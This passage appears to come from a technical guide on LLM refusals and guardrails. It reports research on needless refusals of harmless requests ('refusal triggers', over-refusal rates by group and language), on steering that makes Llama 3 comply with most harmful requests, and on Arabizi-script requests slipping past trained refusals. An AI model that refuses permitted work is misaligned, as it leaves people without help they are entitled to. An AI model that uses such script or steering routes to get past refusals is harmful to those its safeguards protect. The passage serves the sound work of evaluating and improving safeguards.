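A test without answerable questions is harder to interpret. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 invented species of microbe and allowed them to reply "NA". The share of false answers ranged from 0.5% to 92% across models. GPT-5 nano did best, ahead of the larger GPT-5. Results on invented names alone can't show whether GPT-5 nano was better at recognising them or just more likely to reply "NA" to any question.

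*Abstain-R1* (2026) reports how often a model says "I don't know" to a question it could have answered, and how accurate it is on the questions it does answer. It also checks whether the model correctly explains why a question has no answer. Users who left out a detail need that explanation to know what to add.

A model may answer when it should abstain because it misjudges its chance of being right, or because it judges that chance correctly but ignores the stated rule. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) points out that a scoring rule gives a model an incentive but doesn't ensure that it can estimate its own chance of success. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) includes a test that isolates the decision to answer or abstain. The model receives a candidate answer, the probability that it is correct and the scoring rule, then either gives the answer or abstains.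 If it gives an answer with a 60% chance of being right when the rule requires at least 75%, it has failed to follow the rule, regardless of its knowledge of the subject.

A guardrail avoids that particular failure because ordinary software applies the threshold. It can still misjudge the probability.

### More truthful answers, fewer refusals

Improving a model on one measure can make it worse on another. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) steered Llama 3 8B towards truthful answers by changing its activations. They then measured its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, and how often it gave unsafe answers to the harmful requests in two test sets.

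| Strength of steering | Accuracy on TruthfulQA | Unsafe answers, AdvBench | Unsafe answers, StrongReject |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 14.4% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| 1 | 13.8% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 2 | 15.6% | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| 3 | 20.2% | 27.9% | 40.9% |
| 4 | 23.0% | 68.7% | 61.3% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 74.8% | 66.5% |

Mild steering changed little. The strongest steering nearly doubled accuracy, but the model then gave unsafe answers to most of the harmful requests. A developer who measured only truthfulness would have chosen that setting.

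This was one small model from 2024, and steering that strong may disrupt much more than refusals. The damage may also be avoidable. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained the same model on harmless commonsense questions with a standard method, unsafe answers on AdvBench rose from 0.8% to 2.9%. A method designed to protect refusals kept them at 0.6% and lowered average accuracy on the commonsense tests by only about one point.

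In the Oxford warmth study, by contrast, accuracy fell while refusals of harmful requests held steady. Which result a change will affect is hard to predict, so a developer who makes a model warmer or more truthful needs to rerun all the tests. A guardrail that only scores finished answers doesn't alter the model, so it can't weaken the model's own refusals. But it may have to catch many more harmful answers after someone else has altered the model.

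### Harmless words that trigger refusals

Refusal training can teach a model to refuse harmless requests. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a request for help creating a fake testimonial video. Only the fakery is harmful, but training a model to refuse this request also teaches it to associate "create a video" and "can you help me" with refusal. The paper calls such harmless phrases refusal triggers.

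To test the idea, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful part of each training request and keep the rest. A version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 3.6% of these cleaned-up requests before refusal training and all of them after training on refusals alone. When the training also included ordinary harmless requests, it refused 71.4%. The rate fell further, to 45.4%, when GPT-4o reworded the cleaned-up requests to be much less like the originals, as you would expect if the leftover wording was causing the refusals.

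Xue and colleagues then replaced about 22,000 general harmless examples with 248 that resembled the cleaned-up requests. The table shows their average results over five sets of harmless requests and three sets of harmful ones.

| Model and training | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 3, before refusal training | 6.5% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3, general examples | 89.6% | 0.5% |
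| Llama 3, matched examples | 28.5% | 4.4% |
| Qwen 2.5, before refusal training | 3.9% | 85.5% |
| Qwen 2.5, general examples | 67.5% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 2.5, matched examples | 28.5% | 3.2% |

The matched examples prevented most of the needless refusals and let through only a few more harmful requests. Llama 3 refused 96% of a set of school maths problems with general examples and 1% with matched examples. Even with matched examples, both models refused far more harmless requests than before the training. The measurements are rough because a program detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot".

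The harmless twins used to train HaloGuard apply the same remedy to a guardrail.

### Training, a guardrail or both

Zbib and colleagues tested whether adding a guardrail to a trained model makes it safer. They tested five models that can answer in Arabic, using 10,823 harmless and 1,254 harmful requests written by people, none of which appeared in the training data.

Training on refusals alone made the models refuse almost everything. Within ten training steps, three of the five refused more than 80% of harmless requests. Adding helpful answers to the training data worked much better, although the best proportion varied by model. For each model, Zbib and colleagues chose the version with the fewest needless refusals among those that refused at least 90% of harmful requests. They then added Llama Guard 3 to both the original and the trained models. The table shows the share of harmless and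 harmful requests that each version refused.

| Model and type of request | Original | Original with guard | Trained | Trained with guard |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ALLaM, harmless | 19.4% | 19.4% | 16.5% | 16.9% |
| ALLaM, harmful | 86.2% | 86.7% | 92.3% | 89.2% |
| Fanar, harmless | 28.8% | 5.4% | 14.0% | 22.0% |
| Fanar, harmful | 74.7% | 82.2% | 90.0% | 93.7% |
| Llama 3, harmless | 10.6% | 14.0% | 22.0% | 18.5% |
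| Llama 3, harmful | 79.6% | 81.7% | 92.8% | 89.9% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, harmless | 9.5% | 10.1% | 22.6% | 14.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, harmful | 71.1% | 72.8% | 92.8% | 82.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmless | 8.3% | 8.8% | 18.6% | 11.6% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, harmful | 69.9% | 71.5% | 92.4% | 86.9% |

The guard slightly improved refusals of harmful requests in most of the original models, and it helped Fanar a great deal on both measures. Once the models had been trained, it lowered refusals of harmful requests in four of the five. A guard that only blocked answers could not lower a refusal rate, so the setup evidently did something more, and the results may not apply to a simple filter. Llama Guard 3 also doesn't officially support Arabic.

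Small differences in the table may be due to labelling errors. The model that labelled the refusals matched people's final judgments on 88.7% of the checked answers, and two human annotators agreed with each other on 89.0%. Labelling errors could more easily explain ALLaM's fall of 3 points than the smaller Qwen model's fall of about 10.

Whether the training was worthwhile depends on what share of requests are harmful. For the larger Qwen model, training raised the refusal rate by 22.5 points for harmful requests and 10.3 points for harmless ones. If 1% of 10,000 requests were harmful and the same rates applied, the trained model would refuse about 22 more harmful requests and 1,020 more harmless ones, or about 45 needless refusals for each extra harmful request refused. That might be acceptable for blocking advice on weapons but not for blocking mild insults. Raising the target from refusing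 90% of harmful requests to refusing 95% added between 7.8 and 23.4 points of needless refusals, and no tested version of Fanar could reach the higher target.

### Testing on real traffic

Thresholds usually look better on the answers used to choose them than on new ones. The operator therefore needs held-out traffic, meaning answers not used to train the scorers or choose the thresholds. Answers from a later week are better than a random sample from the same week, because they include some of the changes the guardrail will face.

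Ordinary traffic is best for measuring false alarms, and public benchmarks can't replace it. In *TRACE* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that compares 18 guard models, 45% of the final answers are unsafe, so flags are much more likely to be correct there than in ordinary use. Misses are best measured with a purpose-built set of harmful requests, because some violations are too rare in random traffic. OpenAI forecast that 8.6 in 100,000 answers from one model would break a harassment policy, and at that rate a random sample of 100,000 would contain only about nine.

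#### Languages and user groups

A single average can hide a guardrail's poor performance in one language. In the TRACE results for requests, Llama Guard 4 had an F1 of 69.1 in English and 57.4 in Chinese, while Llama Guard 2 scored higher in Chinese (74.5) than in English (69.3). Scores also vary by task. WildGuard had an F1 of 86.4 on requests but 69.9 on final answers, so a guardrail that does well on requests may not do well on answers.

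The script used to write a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. Zbib and colleagues tested their trained models on harmful requests in Arabizi, which is Arabic written in Latin letters. Every model refused less than 90% of them, and three refused less than 55%. The gap is too large to ignore, even though the requests were artificially converted and the automatic labels were less accurate on Arabizi.

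Translating the policy isn't enough either. Pakzad (2026), in *From Evaluation to Guardrails*, reports that guardrails for refugee and asylum advice gave different scores when the same policy was written in English and in Farsi. Some also approved answers containing claims they couldn't check.

Results can differ by the group a request mentions. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts about Jewish people and 11.5% of those about Latino people, its highest rates for any group. In a separate example, Llama 3 8B refused to respond to someone who wrote that they were proud to be Jewish. Airavata showed the opposite failure, giving harmful answers to 9% of hostile prompts about people with mental disabilities.

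Comparisons of refusal rates between groups must separate harmless requests from harmful ones. If one group's sample contains more harmful requests, its overall refusal rate will be higher even when the guardrail treats every group alike. Each group also needs enough requests, because a guardrail that refuses none of 60 harmless requests could still have a true refusal rate as high as about 5%.

#### Log-only trials and later changes

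Before a guardrail blocks anything, it can run in a log-only mode such as AWS's detect mode. People can then label samples of both the answers it would have flagged and those it would have passed. The labels give estimates of false alarms, misses and correct answers that would be lost. The log should also include any rewritten answers, since a rewrite may be worse than the original.

Two versions of a guardrail can run on the same log, and the cases where they disagree deserve the closest attention. At a workshop Pakzad describes, 35 people compared guardrails with and without tools such as web search. The verdicts agreed 90% of the time, but in one case where they differed, the version with tools found a factual error that the other had missed.

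A log-only trial can't show how people react to a refusal. Some will rephrase the question, some will give up, and some will find a worse source. Developers can measure these reactions by releasing the guardrail to a small share of users first.

An unchanged guardrail still needs retesting when the answering model changes. Llama Guard 3 lowered Fanar's needless refusals by 23 points before training and raised them by 8 afterwards. Close results also need repeating. When Zbib and colleagues trained Fanar three times with the same settings, only two of the three versions met the 90% target.

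A provider can change the model behind a hosted service without renaming it. Only one of the nine commercial models in Jordan's main experiment had an identifier that fixed the version. Operators who use a hosted service can run the same requests every week and compare the results, which may reveal changes the provider hasn't announced.
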